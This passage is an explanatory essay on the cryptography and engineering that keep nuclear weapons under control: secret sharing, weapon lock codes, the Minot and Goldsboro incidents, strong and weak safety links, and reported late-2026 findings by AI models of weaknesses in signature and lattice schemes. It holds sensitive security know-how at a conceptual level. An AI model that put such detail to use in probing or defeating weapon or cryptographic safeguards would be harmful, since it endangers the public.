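Anderson extends the idea to holders of different ranks. He imagines a British rule under which, if the prime minister is assassinated, any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals can arm a weapon.

The dealer represents the unlock code as a point C on the vertical axis of a three-dimensional space, then draws a random line through C and gives each minister a point on it. The dealer then picks a random plane containing that line and gives each general a point on the plane. Two ministers can reconstruct the line and find C where it meets the axis. Three generals can reconstruct the plane and find C the same way. A minister's point also lies on the plane, so a minister and two generals can reconstruct it too. Two generals, or a minister and a general, have only two points on the plane, too few to determine it.

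With remainders of 11 again, let the code be 7 and the plane z = 7 + 2x + 5y. One minister receives the point (1, 1, 3), and two generals receive (1, 0, 9) and (0, 1, 1). They know only that the plane has the form z = C + ax + by, so their points give three equations:

- First general: C + a = 9
- Second general: C + b = 1
- Minister: C + a + b = 3

Adding the generals' equations and subtracting the minister's gives C = 9 + 1 − 3 = 7. Without the minister, the generals have two equations and three unknowns, and every value of C fits.

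Shamir's scheme can produce the same rule if some people get more shares than others. For example, if each minister gets three shares, each general gets two, and six are required, then two ministers (six shares), three generals (six), or a minister and two generals (seven) have enough. A minister and one general have only five.

Anderson writes that the fear of a strike on the leadership helped inspire the mathematics of secret sharing, and that military systems typically require any two of n holders to combine their shares. The American missile rules require divided codes but don't specify a mathematical method. With any method, careless succession rules can leave one person with enough to act, for example if a dead commander's share passes to a deputy who already has one.

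### The cost of each threshold

Suppose five people each hold one share. After an attack, each has a 0.5 chance of being reachable and a 0.01 chance of being corrupt. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the holders as independent.

The five holders can be reachable or unreachable in 32 equally likely combinations. Nobody is reachable in one of them, and only one person is reachable in five, so the chance that at least two are reachable is 26/32, or 0.81. The holders form ten possible pairs, and both members of a given pair are corrupt with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so the chance of at least two corrupt holders is about 0.001.

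| Shares needed | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Chance that enough holders are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.81 | 0.001 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.00001 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.00000005 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03 | 0.0000000001 |

Requiring three shares instead of two makes a corrupt launch about a hundred times less likely, but it also leaves the survivors unable to recover the code half the time. For a weapon that exists to retaliate, that is a serious failure to meet the "always" requirement, which is that the weapon must work whenever its use is properly ordered.

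Adding holders can improve both figures. If any three of nine people can recover the code, rather than any two of five, the chance of reaching enough of them rises to 0.91 and the chance that enough are corrupt falls to about 0.00008. However, four more people must be vetted and four more shares guarded.

Even holders who can be reached may refuse to use their shares. If a launch requires three of five shares, any three holders can block it by withholding theirs. Shamir considers this useful because the designer can choose how large a minority needs to be to veto a launch. Anderson notes that military planners can't assume that the people with the keys will agree to start a nuclear war "without discussion or query".

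### Many codes from one master code

After Wiesner's report, Kennedy ordered technical controls on about 7,000 American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. If all the weapons had the same code, a technician who learned it while replacing one bomb's power supply could unlock the rest, but with unrelated codes, the president's message would have to contain thousands of them. By the 1970s, the president also needed to be able to release selected groups, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany.

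A one-way function solves both problems. Headquarters feeds the master code and a weapon's number into the function to get that weapon's code, so one master code can cover any number of weapons. A technician who learns the code for weapon 17 can't compute the code for weapon 18. If headquarters had simply added 17 to the master code, the technician could subtract 17 to recover the master code and unlock every weapon.

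Designers can also repeat the process in stages. The master code produces a code for Germany, which produces a code for the artillery there, which produces the codes for individual shells. An officer who receives the artillery code can unlock those shells but can't work out the codes for bombs in Turkey.

The master code has to be much longer than the codes people type in. If it had only 12 digits, a technician who knew one weapon's code could try all trillion possible master codes on a computer and see which ones produced it. At a billion guesses a second, this would take about 17 minutes, and a second weapon's code would help rule out false matches. Limiting wrong attempts at the lock wouldn't help, because the technician makes the guesses on the computer. With a random master code of 39 digits, the same search would take more than a billion billion years.

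If a president releases a master code in a false alarm, the code is no longer secret, and staff have to replace the codes in all the weapons it covers. Anderson lists this kind of recovery among the things a real system needs.

He also writes that American systems now use public-key cryptography so that a technician who takes one weapon apart can't learn how to unlock another. A weapon could, for example, store a public key and respond only to orders signed with the matching private key, which is kept elsewhere. But the released part of a Sandia National Laboratories course on nuclear weapons mentions only a prototype public-key lock that had not gone into service. Permissive action link codes of six or twelve digits are also too short for any known public-key method. The technology may have entered service later, or it may protect the equipment that distributes the codes instead of the locks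 themselves, but the published evidence is too thin to tell.

### Five checks at Minot

The figures for shared control assume that people fail independently. If there were a one in a thousand chance that a single lie or threat would win over all five holders, the risk for three-of-five control would be about a hundred times higher than in the table. The 2007 incident at Minot Air Force Base, in which crews mistakenly sent six live warheads to Louisiana, is a good test of this assumption.

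The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. The Air Force was removing the warheads from cruise missiles and then moving the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in packages of six, called pylons. Staff at Minot replaced one scheduled pylon with another whose parts would expire sooner. They updated the movement plan but not the documents crews used each day, so the crews collected the original pylon, which still had its warheads.

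Five people or groups could have caught this mistake. The crew that opened the storage building should have spent about 45 minutes checking every weapon inside, but did not do so properly. The towing crew began hitching up the trailer before that inspection was over. The control centre, the crew chief at the aircraft and the bomber's navigator then missed the mistake too.

Official accounts list the failures differently. The Defense Science Board leaves out the control centre, while the US Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007) leaves out the crew chief and counts the early hitching as a separate error.

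The groups worked from the same out-of-date information and probably all believed that the missiles were harmless. They also shared some bad habits. Crews had once marked harmless pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by then crews at Minot used only a sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed handover with serial numbers for bomber weapons, although it still required one for the warheads of land-based missiles. Defense Science Board investigators who talked to other crews found that some did not think "verify" meant physically checking.

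The Air Force called the event an isolated incident. In *An "Isolated Incident"* (2007), the arms control scholar Lewis replied that such incidents may be very rare but are seldom isolated. In a statement at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator John Warner also noted that the description seemed at odds with the Air Force's own findings of a long decline in discipline. The critics have the better case, since crews not involved in the flight had the same misunderstandings.

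Nobody noticed the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours, until a crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found them. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed handovers, with serial numbers checked each time. Signed handovers and locks that need two codes both make it harder to skip a step. But cryptography can only require two keys. It cannot ensure that the people holding them think independently, and both may turn their keys if they have read the same wrong schedule.

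## What stops a seized or damaged weapon from being detonated?

Rules about who may give an order and who holds the codes protect a weapon only while its owner has it. If someone steals the weapon, or the aircraft carrying it crashes, the remaining protection has to be inside the weapon. In American weapons, a coded lock called a permissive action link (PAL) protects against a thief or a disobedient officer, and a set of safety switches protects against accidents. The government has published numerical limits for accidents, but the public evidence about theft is little more than one confident sentence in a 1987 book.

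### Why the weapons got locks

By the early 1960s the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons with NATO forces. Sometimes their only protection was a sentry with a carbine beside a loaded German aircraft. On 29 May 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memo on the options. Eight days later, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to locks for all the weapons assigned to NATO, including those in American hands. This was the widest of five options and would cost about $23 million. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although *Nuclear Command and Control* presents it as a response to the crisis.

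Wiesner listed four aims for a lock, each technically harder than the last:

- stopping one deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- stopping American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it

He wrote that the last aim "cannot be fully achieved" until engineers could build weapons that would destroy themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. He still recommended going ahead with existing equipment, using an electromechanical lock for most bombs and longer-range missiles and mechanical combination locks as a stopgap for some other weapons.

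Many officers opposed locking the weapons. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that they resented the suggestion that the military couldn't be trusted and feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. The second objection had some merit, since a locked weapon is useless if the code never arrives. Wiesner answered that a president could release the codes to the field whenever circumstances demanded it. The generals came to accept the locks because they could then keep weapons near the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

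Installation of the locks was slow. In 1974 some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks, and in 1981 about half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks. American submarine missiles got a coded control only by 1997.

PAL codes grew from four digits to six and then to twelve. Engineers label the generations of lock by letter, and category F, which takes twelve digits, is the newest that public accounts describe. The American weapons laboratories found that troops couldn't use codes longer than about twelve digits in battlefield conditions. Newer PALs respond to several codes, so one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons. Staff can also change the codes in the field after a false alarm.

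### Guessing the code

A lock that allows unlimited wrong codes only delays a thief, who can work through every number. Later PALs permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. The actual limit isn't public, so the following figures assume ten tries and a random code:

| Length of code | Possible codes | Chance of guessing it in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
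| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |

According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, planners assume that a hostile government would sacrifice some stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that works. With fifty weapons and ten tries on each, it would have 500 tries. The chance of unlocking at least one weapon would be about 1 in 2,000 with six-digit codes and 1 in 2 billion with twelve-digit codes.

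A faster computer doesn't improve these odds if the thief can test guesses only on the lock itself. The code also has to be random and secret. If Blair is right that Minuteman crews knew their launch panels were set to eight zeroes, the number of digits made no difference.

### Getting around the lock

Designers can calculate how to protect a code against guessing, but it is much harder to stop a thief with a workshop from bypassing the lock and arming the weapon another way. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer's view that bypassing a PAL should be as hard as removing a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". Bellovin advises designers of any access control to find the one path everyone has to take and block it.

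Early PALs were difficult but possible to bypass. Designers can put the lock out of reach in larger weapons, but some weapons are too small and simple for that. The Army's atomic demolition munitions, which soldiers carried to the target, had to be stored in containers that detected tampering.

Making a lock hard to reach delays a thief, but one with a well-equipped laboratory could still study the weapon, make mistakes and try again. With tamper response, the weapon's protective mechanisms make it permanently unusable if its sensors detect interference, which is what Wiesner had asked for in 1962. A thief then has to do everything right the first time, and would need another weapon to try again after a failure.

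This protection has drawbacks. If it triggers by mistake, it ruins a good weapon, which violates the "always" requirement. Maintenance crews have to switch it off with a separate code, so that code and the devices that store the codes need guarding too. It also protects only against a nuclear explosion, and some of the mechanisms described in published accounts would scatter plutonium.

The best-known claim about whether a stolen weapon can be detonated comes from a 1987 book by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, quoted in *Nuclear Command and Control*. They wrote that a thief with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national weapons laboratory "would be unable to successfully cause a detonation without knowing the code".

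Stein and Feaver state the property clearly and assume a formidable adversary, but they give no probability and say only that the claim is "currently believed". Most of the public evidence for it is about how the devices are designed and tested. Independent teams check the designs, and competing agencies try to break them. In one test, engineers set off the protective charge in a control device of the kind carried on airborne command posts, and found that chip fragments one millimetre across had survived. Programmers then split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart, so that no fragment of that size could contain a whole key.

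Tests like this find flaws, but outsiders can't tell how many remain. After much library research and several freedom of information requests, Bellovin concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work. The claim is plausible given the effort behind it, but it is an expert judgement that nobody outside the programme can check.

### Setting a limit for accidents

Officials took some time to agree on a limit for accidents. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early Department of Defense study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs.

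By the late 1960s, agencies were estimating the risk of an explosion in ways that couldn't be compared. Some calculated the chance of an explosion once an accident had happened, while others multiplied this by the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, a defense official, set the limits that still apply, a one-in-a-billion chance of an explosion over a weapon's normal lifetime and a one-in-a-million chance per accident. Because the second limit assumes an accident has happened, designers can't meet it by arguing that accidents are rare.

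The safety record is far too short to show that weapons meet these limits. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if each accident had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 32 caused one. And in several of the early accidents, the nuclear material wasn't inside the bomb.

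Testing also can't directly show that a switch fails less than once in a million times. To be 95 percent confident of that, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure. Wolfgang points out that this would take far more parts than factories ever make for the weapons themselves. For comparison, Sandia Lab News (2013) reported the completion of the 1,000th strong link for the W76-1 warhead. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes only about 3,000 trials, so designers use two safety devices with that target and rely on both.

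### Strong links and weak links

The modern design came out of experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for most non-nuclear parts of American weapons. Its engineers assembled a "burned board room" to show visiting officials what fire did to parts that were supposed to keep electricity away from the detonators. Circuit boards had melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch.

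The engineers responded with three principles. First, a barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from outside energy. Second, the switches that let energy through the barrier, called strong links, respond only to a signal unlike anything an accident would produce. Third, designers make sure that an accident severe enough to destroy the barrier and the strong links will first permanently disable a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate.

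Wolfgang compares a strong link in a fire to a steel combination lock, and a weak link to an ice cream bar. The lock may eventually soften and open, but the ice cream will have melted long before, and the weapon can't work once the weak link has failed. Engineers call this the "thermal race". Safety in a long fire therefore depends on the weak link failing first, however good the strong link is.

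Under the American rule of "authorization, environment, intent", the PAL code provides the authorization, and the crew shows its intent by sending a unique signal. Atomic demolition munitions never fly, so a special container replaces the sensors that check the environment.

### A signal that accidents are unlikely to make

The unique signal is a sequence of 24 events, each either A or B. (*Nuclear Command and Control* gives 22 bits, but the Sandia engineers who developed the signal give 24.) *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) compares it to a maze with a choice of two directions at every step. A single wrong event locks the switch in its safe position. An accident that produced As and Bs at random would get all 24 right about once in 16.8 million tries.

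Accidents aren't random, however. A damaged circuit may produce far more As than Bs. Suppose the designers had chosen a pattern of 23 As followed by one B, and an accident produced an A 23 times out of 24. The chance of matching the pattern would be

(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 1 in 64.

If the pattern has twelve As and twelve Bs, a bias towards either type of event makes a match less likely. With a chance p of producing an A, the probability of a match is p¹² × (1 − p)¹². The worst case is when p is one half, which gives a probability of 1 in 16.8 million.

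Equal numbers of A and B events aren't enough, because a loose wire swinging between two contacts could produce A, B, A, B and so on, exactly matching an alternating pattern. The designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that A is followed by another A about as often as by B. They rely more on engineering judgement for other rules, such as allowing no more than four identical events in a row.

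Each safety subsystem only has to fail less than once in 1,000 to 10,000 times, so a signal length of 24 leaves a margin of a factor of more than 1,000 for unforeseen biases. Cooper, Johnston and colleagues consider the approach mathematically sound in *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report* (2003), but they describe many unsolved problems that bear on the risk of departing from it.

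If the whole arming signal were stored in the weapon or the aircraft, a fault could release it all at once. So the equipment has to pass on the signal one event at a time, and the weapon doesn't contain the signal until the crew deliberately arms it. Crews also train with a different pattern, because an overlooked memory in the system might still hold the training signal when a live weapon is connected.

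The real pattern is usually unclassified, since keeping out a thief is the job of the PAL.

### Multiplying two small numbers

If two strong links each fail once in 1,000 accidents, and their failures are independent, both fail in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each link's failures have a cause that disables both links. Such a cause arises once in 10,000 accidents. The remaining failures, 9 in 10,000 for each link, are independent. The chance of losing both links is then

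0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than the requirement, although each link is exactly as reliable as before.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that two links fail | Chance that three links fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
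| 10 percent | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

The table is calculated on the assumption that a common cause disables every link. Once a tenth of failures have a common cause, adding a third link makes almost no difference, and the only useful improvement is to find and remove the common causes.

The designers give each strong link its own unique signal pattern and avoid long stretches that appear in both. If the links shared a signal, one wrong connection could carry it from the first to the second. The designers also expect an accident to defeat some of the protection. In normal conditions, Wolfgang counts three switches, each with a failure rate of one in 1,000, for a combined rate of one in a billion. In an accident, he assumes that the simplest of the three has already failed and relies on the two strong links.

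Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, credits the success of this approach partly to using simple mechanical parts and avoiding software. Simplicity helps because engineers can check a few parts for shared weaknesses much more thoroughly than they can check a large system. Leveson warns that adding up the reliability of separate parts gives the wrong answer when the parts affect one another, and that a system can be unsafe even if every part works as specified.

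### Goldsboro

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a weapon needed four separate control mechanisms to detonate. An accident in 1961 tested this reasoning.

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina, carrying two hydrogen bombs, both set to "safe". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes how the breakup pulled out safety pins and triggered other actions that normally required a person, starting the arming sequence in both bombs.

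One bomb landed by parachute with little damage. Weaver cites a 1969 memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, who found that the accident had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", was still in the safe position and prevented an explosion.

The other bomb fell freely and was further from exploding because one arming step never took place. But the impact turned the indicator of its safety switch to "armed" and broke the contacts it needed to detonate. A crash could therefore move the same kind of switch that had saved the first bomb.

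A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one that a crew has dropped on purpose, so sensors that respond to a fall can all work correctly and still let the sequence continue. Suppose the designers had estimated that each of the four mechanisms would fail in one crash out of 100. Multiplying the four figures gives a chance of one in 100 million that all of them fail, but only if the failures are independent. If one breakup defeats three mechanisms together, only the switch remains, and the chance of disaster is one in 100.

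The National Security Archive notes that the switch on the first bomb worked as intended. Jones concluded, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, that this type of bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert. Both are right, because the switch worked but no other safeguard remained. Jones also knew of several flights on which shorted wires or human error had already left such a switch enabled.

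Ordinary power from the aircraft could operate many of the older switches, so a loose wire could operate them too. The newer strong link requires the correct sequence of 24 events, which a crash is very unlikely to supply.

Leveson also mentions the bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968, neither of which caused a nuclear explosion. However, they provide little evidence about the newer design, which Sandia National Laboratories says was first used in the B61-5 bomb in 1977.

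Replacing the older weapons took decades. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's reviewers found that they couldn't calculate how unsafe a weapon would be in some accidents, and they identified four types that needed urgent attention. Senior officials decided that it was acceptable to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, since no weapon had ever detonated by accident. In 1990, only half the weapons had the new design. By 2012, according to Wolfgang, all modern American weapons followed its principles.

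## How long does a cryptographic guarantee last?

A digital signature is less durable than the strong links in a nuclear weapon, because it relies on a mathematical problem that someone may learn to solve. The strong links will keep rejecting random signals whatever mathematicians discover. In late 2026 two AI companies disclosed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and the US government told the operators of its most sensitive systems to replace older methods sooner than planned.

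### The disclosures of late 2026

Most digital signatures in use rely on the difficulty of either finding the prime factors of a very large number (RSA) or undoing a long chain of arithmetic steps on a curve (elliptic-curve methods). A large quantum computer could solve both problems by using quantum physics to take shortcuts that ordinary computers can't. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already published replacements. The main ones are ML-DSA, for signatures, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

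On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published results about lattices that its unreleased models had found. The most important is a new quantum attack on "structured" lattices, the kind used in the ML-DSA and ML-KEM standards. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to a panel of cryptographers, whose verdict was published the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

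The result matters because of how the number of steps in the attack grows with the size of the lattice's structured blocks. Let n be the size of each block. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The new attack belongs to a family in which the number grows much more slowly. In a simplified version that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same doubling raises the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, so designers gain little security by enlarging the blocks.

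The real attack has far larger exponents than this example. The panel estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. ML-DSA and ML-KEM also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing to adopt the standards.

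Two days later, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a separate warning. The NSA sets the rules for cryptography in American classified and military systems. It said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some cryptography already in service, and it told operators to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods such as ML-DSA that should resist quantum computers (NSA, 2026). Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a joint statement from the same day in which the NSA and two other agencies wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

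Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NSA was referring to a different discovery from the lattice attack. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that this discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws had always existed in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

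### What remains secret

Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms. Whitehouse declined to say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the statement NIST published on 3 December contains no technical details, and the people who know them are apparently sworn to secrecy.

Outsiders have had to guess from the NSA's advice. The agency told operators to look in particular for certain unapproved methods. Its list included every elliptic curve except two large ones, but not RSA. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The cryptographer Schneier (2026) came to a similar view in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. He later added that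 a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers use that word for anything weaker than expected. The guess is plausible, but the NSA did not say in its guidance that any method on the list has failed.

No public source shows whether nuclear systems use the affected algorithms. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA approves none of the listed methods for national security systems, a category that includes nuclear command. That is only partly reassuring, because the NSA is asking the operators of those systems to search for unapproved methods. The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) lists nuclear weapons authorization first among the missions that insecure communications would endanger, but doesn't specify which algorithms protect that authorization.

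The phrase "immediate and widespread" also allows for a narrower threat. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That is less reassuring for a nuclear command system than for a bank, because the system's main opponents are other states. Another government could have found the flaws first, since they have always existed, although there is no public evidence that one did.

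### What better mathematics can break

The mechanisms in a nuclear command system differ greatly in how much they have to fear from a new discovery:

| Mechanism | What its security depends on | What a mathematical advance could do |
|---|---|---|
| One-time authentication tag | A random key, used once | Nothing |
| Secret sharing | A random curve and too few stolen shares | Nothing |
| Limit on wrong codes at a weapon's lock | A random code and a working counter | Nothing |
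| Symmetric cipher or ordinary authentication code | No method much faster than trying every key | Little so far |
| Weapon codes computed from a master code | A one-way function | Little so far |
| RSA or elliptic-curve signature | Factoring or elliptic-curve problems | Everything, with a large quantum computer and possibly sooner |
| ML-DSA signature | Structured lattice problems | Nothing practical so far, possibly everything |

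One-time tags and secret sharing are secure because the opponent doesn't have enough information to break them, and the limit on wrong codes protects a weapon because a thief can test guesses only on the weapon itself. But if headquarters computes each weapon's code from a master code with a one-way function, a thief who has one weapon's code and can reverse the function can find all the others.

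Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides hold the same key, have lasted well. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles a message in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key. Nobody has broken the full ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing under one key, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion messages a second. A nuclear command centre sends few messages and lets no enemy choose them.

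Quantum computers help attackers less against symmetric ciphers than against signatures. The best general quantum method for finding a key, which Lov Grover published in 1996, takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps and a 256-bit key about 2¹²⁸, so designers can restore the lost strength by doubling the key length.

Public-key methods can't have unconditional security, because the public key determines the private one. In a toy scheme, the private key is an exponent, and the public key is the remainder when 2 raised to that exponent is divided by 11. If the private key is 6, then 2⁶ = 64 and the public key is 9. Anyone who sees the 9 can try the exponents 1, 2, 3 and so on until 6 gives the same result. Real schemes use numbers so large that this search is hopeless, but someone may find a faster method.

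HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. After experts had reviewed it for two years, Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in its lattice that nobody had exploited, in about 60 hours of work. Using the symmetry cuts the expected number of steps needed to find a private key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, the time falls from about 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, and HAWK's designers have withdrawn it.

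*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) mentions speculation that AI might soon settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes and the solving method were fast in practice, no one-way function would be safe, so symmetric ciphers would fail along with signatures. One-time tags and secret sharing would survive. Most experts expect the answer to be no. But according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture about how hard some problems must be, and researchers have used the result to slightly speed up attacks on structured lattices.

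### Reading old messages and forging new ones

An opponent can record encrypted messages today and read them decades later, once the cipher can be broken. A forger has less time, because a false order can deceive a crew only while the crew still relies on the broken scheme. The NSA (2026) called the first danger "harvest now, decrypt later" and the second "trust now, exploit later".

If a war plan has to stay secret for 25 years and new equipment will take ten years to arrive, the last message about the plan sent on the old equipment needs protection until year 35. An opponent who breaks the old cipher in year 20 can read every recorded message about the plan while the plan still needs to be secret. A signature on an order needs to resist forgery only until crews stop accepting the old signatures in year ten, so planners usually replace encryption first.

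This order of work has exceptions that matter for weapons. Many devices check a signature before they install new software, using a public key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. If a device serves for thirty years and the key can't be changed, the signature method has to stay secure for all thirty. The Department of War's list of dangers from a quantum computer includes malware installed in weapon systems through updates with forged signatures.

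Stored keys are another exception. Suppose a command centre sends a submarine keys for one-time tags over a link secured by elliptic-curve cryptography, and an enemy records the transmission. If the enemy breaks the link's cryptography five years later, it can forge orders with any keys the submarine hasn't yet used. Although one-time tags are unconditionally secure in theory, these would be only as secure as the link that carried their keys. Since launch keys normally go unused, they could remain exposed for as long as the crew keeps them.

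The American system may have this problem to some degree. The Department of War says that its most trusted encryption devices all get their keys from the NSA's Key Management Infrastructure, and that the NSA will adapt this system to post-quantum algorithms. This suggests that older public-key methods now protect some of these key deliveries. Delivering sealed packages by courier would avoid the problem, and the sealed authenticators in missile crews' safes may well arrive that way.

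### The price of unconditional security

Encryption with one-time keys can withstand any future discovery, but someone has to make the keys, deliver them, guard them until use and destroy them afterwards. Each step can fail in its own way, which helps explain why governments also use other methods.

The keys in a one-time pad must be random and never reused. During the Second World War, a Soviet organization that printed the pads duplicated some pages, and American codebreakers used the repetitions to read part of the Soviet traffic.

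Delivering secret keys is hard mainly because so much key material is needed. For 1,000 units to talk privately to one another, they need 499,500 shared keys, one for each pair of units, whereas public-key methods need only 1,000 key pairs. A one-time pad also uses up as much key as there is message, so a single video feed of five million bits a second would need 54 gigabytes of fresh key every day. Short launch orders from one headquarters avoid most of this burden.

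Guarding the keys means trusting the people who handle them. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, began selling key lists to the Soviet Union in 1967, and his spy ring lasted until 1985. Better ciphers would not have stopped him. Destroying used keys matters because they can still do harm. If several submarines share a key and one of them misses an order, anyone who captures the key from another boat can use it to send a false order to the submarine that missed the real one.

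Quantum key distribution sends keys as faint pulses of light, and an eavesdropper is revealed by disturbing them. The NSA explains in its *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* why it doesn't recommend the method for national security systems, although sellers sometimes promise security guaranteed by the laws of physics. The receiver still has to check who sent the pulses, which takes either public-key cryptography or keys delivered in advance. The method also needs dedicated fibre or carefully managed transmitters, and often relay stations with trusted staff. And because it stops when it detects interference, an enemy can block it by interfering. For a submerged submarine that may receive only slow radio, it would be a poor substitute for having a courier deliver keys before departure.

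The Department of War bans the technology as a defence against quantum computers. It also rejects pre-shared keys as a way for most equipment to meet its new requirements, but it exempts high-assurance devices that get their keys through the NSA and some older key-delivery arrangements in use before 2010. The strategy doesn't say whether either exemption covers nuclear orders, but both would suit a system that sends few messages to known recipients.

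### Whether to trust young algorithms

The NSA's warning initially surprised Schneier. Post-quantum algorithms are relatively new, so cryptographers have studied them less than the methods they replace. He thought this should make them more vulnerable to AI, so it seemed strange to turn to them for safety.

Like HAWK, SIKE is a precedent for this worry. It was also a candidate in NIST's search for post-quantum standards, and researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. Both schemes had looked sound to the experts who reviewed them.

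Schneier inferred from the NSA's list of methods to look for that the older elliptic curves were the ones at risk. Valsorda also favours the new standards because the lattice results show that AI companies have been trying to break ML-DSA and ML-KEM and have found nothing better than a purely theoretical attack. He thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 might serve, but only as a stopgap, because attacks improve and quantum computers are still coming.

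Valsorda's case for moving now is the stronger one, since a quantum computer would certainly break the old methods. But a failed attack is good evidence only if the attackers tried hard, and outsiders don't know how hard they tried. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they put into each.

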